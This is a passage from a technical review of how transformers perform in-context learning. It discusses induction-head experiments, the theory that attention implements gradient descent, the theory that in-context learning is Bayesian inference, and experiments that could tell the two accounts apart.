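The snippets strengthened the signs of induction only in the smaller models. In those models, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier, and slightly more heads showed some induction. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction peaks, and 12 of its examined heads showed some induction, compared with 6 in the best Bi-Induct model. The abstract's statement that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity" therefore doesn't fit the largest model. The reversed snippets did not produce heads that copy backwards at any size.

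The models did not learn better from context either. On 14 standard benchmarks, average scores with and without snippets differed by only a few tenths of a point. On 19 simpler tasks from the function-vector study by Todd and colleagues, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the smaller models performed about equally well with or without snippets. At 1 billion parameters, the model without snippets did clearly better.

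To see whether the models depended on their induction heads, Sabry and Belz removed the strongest one in each layer. The table shows the change in the average score on the 19 tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's score. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
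|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With same-order snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

All the models depended on these heads to some extent, and at every size, removing them caused the largest drop in the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct spreads induction over more heads, so that each matters less. But the effect of removing random heads varied a good deal, and after subtracting it, the drop at 0.5 billion parameters is larger for the model with same-order snippets (14.1 points) than for the one trained only on natural text (10.4 points). The conclusion is better supported for the largest models, where the one trained only on natural text still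 has the largest drop after the subtraction.

The ablation also doesn't separate copying from carrying task information. Sabry and Belz did not use an exclusion rule like Yin and Steinhardt's, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads. Several of the tasks also require the model to pick a word from the prompt, where copying is useful anyway.

The snippets made the models worse at predicting natural text. In the smallest models, perplexity on natural text (lower is better) was 21.8 without snippets and 25.8 with same-order snippets. At 1 billion parameters, it was 14.1 and 14.9. Because the snippets replaced natural text, these models had less ordinary language to learn from, which may have cancelled out a small benefit from the extra practice at copying.

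## Theories of in-context learning and how far they reach

Removing heads or changing the training can show which parts of a model matter for in-context learning, but not what calculation those parts carry out. Two theories describe what the calculation might be. In the first, the layers fit a small model to the examples in the prompt by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. In the second, the model infers from the prompt which task it is being given, in line with Bayes' rule. Yousefi and colleagues appeal to both theories, although the rise in probe accuracy they found would fit either.

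### A step of gradient descent in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for $y$ at $x=3$. One way to answer is to fit the model $\hat y = wx$ by gradient descent, starting from $w=0$ and using the error $\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2$ on the examples. A step of size $s$ changes $w$ by $s\sum_i (y_i-wx_i)\,x_i$. With $s=0.2$, the first step gives $w=0.2\times(1\times2+2\times4)=2$, so the prediction is $2\times3=6$.

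Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that one attention head can produce the same number. They leave out the softmax and assume that each token contains both coordinates of a point. The head's query and key matrices read only the $x$ coordinates, so the token for $x=3$ gives the first point a score of $3\times1=3$ and the second a score of $3\times2=6$. The value matrix reads only the $y$ coordinates. Multiplying values by scores and scaling by 0.2 gives $0.2\times(2\times3+4\times6)=6$. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the $N$ examples, so 0.2 corresponds to their learning rate divided by $N$.)

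For inputs and outputs with several dimensions, the general identity is

$$\Big(s\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}\Big)\,x \;=\; s\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

The left side computes the weights and then applies them, while the right side is the attention sum. The matrix on the left has one rank-one term per example, but an injected task vector supplies only one. The limit that Dong and colleagues derived comes from this difference.

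The identity proves that the architecture can carry out a step of gradient descent, given the right weights and no softmax, but not that a trained language model has such weights. The head also never computes the matrix on the left. With several inputs, the hidden state at the query would therefore contain the prediction but not the weights behind it, so a probe for those weights could fail there even on a model that performs gradient descent exactly.

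### What training finds

To test whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs from a wider range than in training, which is stronger evidence than agreement on familiar problems.

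Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied the same question mathematically in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that the optimal weights implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by different amounts in different directions.

Von Oswald and colleagues' models with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well. When $x$ and $y$ were in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step, apparently because the first layer had to merge each pair into one token. The agreement with gradient descent was worse with softmax attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited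 part of in-context learning.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained ordinary transformers with softmax on regression problems with eight inputs. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the deep models matched the smallest set, which is also the one least squares gives. This doesn't rule out gradient descent, which also reaches the smallest solution if it starts from zero and runs long enough.

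### Probing for an algorithm's intermediate results

Akyürek and colleagues also probed a trained model for two intermediate quantities that the proposed algorithms compute. These were the moment vector $X^{\top}Y$, which for the two points above is the single number $1\times2+2\times4=10$, and the least-squares weight vector, here $10/5=2$. On problems with four inputs, the moment vector became decodable around layer 7 of 16 and the weights around layer 12, which is the order in which an algorithm would need them.

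To check whether the probe itself might be computing the moments, they trained a second transformer on problems that all had the same weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the moments much less accurately from this model, and they also did badly on the input layer of the original model. The original model therefore likely computes something close to these quantities. But a small non-linear probe did better than a linear one, so the model does not store them in the linear form that the theoretical constructions use.

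The probes are less informative about which algorithm the model runs, because the candidate algorithms share their first step. The table shows the slope each algorithm gives for two prompts whose points lie on $y=2x$.

| Method | Calculation | (1, 2), (2, 4) | (1, 2), (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.2 | $0.2\sum x_iy_i$ | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Least squares | $\sum x_iy_i\,/\sum x_i^2$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
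| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | $\sum x_iy_i\,/\,(\sum x_i^2+1)$ | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Bayesian estimate, prior and noise variance 1 | $\sum x_iy_i\,/\,(\sum x_i^2+1)$ | 1.67 | 1.82 |

All four methods start from $\sum x_iy_i$. On the first prompt, gradient descent and least squares also give the same answer, and they give different answers only on a prompt with differently spaced points. The last two rows agree on every prompt. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, their models' answers were closest to ridge regression with the penalty that makes it the Bayesian estimate. This supports the Bayesian theory as a description of the answers, but a network could reach the same answers by solving the equations directly or by taking many small gradient steps.

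A probe could distinguish more algorithms by following an estimate through the layers. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent. Newton's method is one such method. On the first prompt, with a starting step of 0.05, the successive slopes would be:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
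|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 1.53 |
| Newton's method | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.98 |

Gradient descent removes a quarter of the remaining error at each update, while Newton's method squares the fraction of error that remains. But fast convergence doesn't show that a model uses Newton's method, because the variant of gradient descent that fitted von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models also converges faster than the plain version.

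### Gradient descent and pretrained language models

All these networks were trained only on regression problems. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that such results show what some transformers can do, and tests whether LLaMA-7B, which was trained on ordinary text, does the same.

Their most general argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, whereas a batch gradient step does not, because it adds up the examples' contributions. LLaMA's output probabilities changed when the researchers rearranged eight examples of a news classification task. The changes were larger than those caused by reordering examples during fine-tuning with methods that process them one after another. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, though a model could still carry out an approximate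 version that gives more weight to some positions.

Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA with examples in its prompt to LLaMA fine-tuned on the same examples. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between these two setups than between two prompts that listed the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of 0.42 on news topics and 0.49 on sentiment. It took 512 examples to reach 0.69 and 0.75, roughly the accuracy of prompting with far fewer.

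These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that the network fits a small implicit model inside its hidden states while its own weights stay fixed. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, but acknowledged that they could not search all possible sub-models.

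They also object that the constructed query and key matrices consist almost entirely of zeros, unlike LLaMA's. This objection is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the head computes. Their question about the scaling factor is harder to answer, because in the construction the factor depends on the number of examples, and nothing explains how a model would adjust it from one prompt to the next.

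Tests that fit learning rules to a pretrained model's answers can also be ambiguous, because different rules can produce similar answers. Xiong and colleagues found that a prototype learner described the models better than online gradient descent, which corrects its errors after each example. But if the labels are +1 and −1 and equally common, one batch gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to the difference between the two class averages. A prototype learner uses the same direction, though its threshold may differ. The result is therefore evidence against online gradient descent, but hardly any evidence against the single batch step that von Oswald and colleagues constructed.

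Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extended the approach to prompts in which each example comes with a score. They showed that attention can weight examples by their scores as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores, but a model that only imitated the best-scoring examples would show the same correlation.

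### Inferring the task

The Bayesian theory starts from the training text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. It can then do the same with the examples in a prompt:

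$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

Suppose two concepts, copying a word and giving its past tense, have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and "went" follows "go->" with probability 0.02 under copying and 0.8 under past tense. The example "go->went" then multiplies the odds of past tense by 40, from 1:9 to 40:9, which raises its probability to 0.82. A second example of equal strength raises it to 0.99. If "sang" follows "sing->" with the same two probabilities, the model's overall probability for "sang" rises from 0.10 without examples to 0.66 with one and 0.80 with two. The ambiguous example "put->put" would leave the odds almost unchanged.

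Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary documents. In a biography, an occupation usually follows a nationality, but in a prompt, another person's name may follow "German". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the unusual format. They assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states, and that the language model has learned the text's distribution perfectly.

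The theorem is therefore about the distribution of the text and applies to any network that has learned it. On an artificial data set of this kind, in-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that needs no attention. The theory also does not predict whether or where hidden states should contain a probability for each concept.

### Coin flips and the order of examples

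A model's answers are difficult to test against Bayes' rule without knowing its prior, since some prior will justify almost any single answer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested a property that holds for every prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's average prediction stays the same as it generates further data itself. For example, after 15 heads in 50 flips, a learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of $16/52 \approx 0.31$. If it then generates 24 more flips and predicts the next one, its predictions must still average about 0.31 over many repetitions.

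Falck and colleagues gave Llama-2, Mistral and several GPT models a sequence of 50 coin flips to continue. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When the continuation was 100 flips long, the models left that range more often. Tests with normally distributed numbers and with short texts about symptoms and diseases also showed clear departures from Bayesian behavior. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

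Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact Bayesian prediction fails and measure how many more bits a model needs than a Bayesian predictor to encode the next symbol. After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 when there were four. The 14-billion-parameter version needed about half as many. These figures were calculated after mixing each prediction with 1% of a uniform guess. For pairs of numbers related by a noisy line, Qwen2.5-7B needed more extra bits, 0.39 after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

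*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and deviate mainly because their priors are poor. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models are more consistent with the rule.

Close agreement on coin flips says little about the mechanism, though. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to all $n$ earlier flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and twice that weight to the first token of the prompt, which contributes ½. With $k$ heads, its output is

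$$\frac{k+2\cdot\frac12}{n+2}=\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

exactly the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior. The head only takes an average, and nothing in it corresponds to a distribution over possible coins.

Models do much worse when they have to state probabilities for several hypotheses. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein, giving them all the probabilities needed to work out which class a sample belongs to. Without written reasoning, models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 gave probabilities far from the correct distribution after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle versions without an exact formula by writing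 and running its own simulations.

The improvement shows that these models can apply Bayes' rule when they write out the calculation. It is not evidence that their layers apply it internally when processing few-shot examples. A model might also predict the next symbol almost optimally without being able to report the probabilities of the hypotheses, so Filbry and colleagues' results for models answering without written reasoning don't contradict those of Chlon and colleagues.

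### How the training data changes the algorithm

A transformer may also use different algorithms depending on its training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and varied the diversity of those functions. When diversity was low, the models could learn in context only functions similar to those in training. Above a certain diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions.

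Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found four regimes. A network either memorised its training sources or generalised to new ones, and in each case it relied on the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs. Different subcircuits carried out these computations, and the boundaries between memorising and generalising depended on the diversity of the data. A result about one small transformer may therefore not hold even for the same architecture trained on other data, and language models are trained on text far more varied than any of these data sets.

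### Observations that would separate the accounts

The Bayesian theory describes which answers a model should give, and gradient descent is a way of computing answers, so both can be true of the same model. Their predictions differ when the training tasks leave gaps. Suppose a model has seen only lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 3, with some noise, and then gets the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Both slopes miss the points by equal amounts. A Bayesian model should divide its probability at $x=3$ between values near 3 and values near 9, with little near 6 if the noise is small. A model that fits a line to the prompt should answer 6. If the training included enough different slopes, both would answer about 6 and the test would not distinguish them. To test a pretrained language model this way, a researcher would first have to find tasks with such a gap between them, which is difficult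 without knowing what the training text contained.

To find out whether the layers compute the answer by gradient descent, a researcher would have to change an intermediate estimate. Suppose a probe finds a slope of 0.88 at some layer of a model that appears to take gradient steps of size 0.05, and the researcher replaces it with 3 without changing the prompt. If later layers continue the descent, they should correct the slope to 2.75, then 2.56, and so on towards 2. If they only apply the estimate, the model should answer 9.
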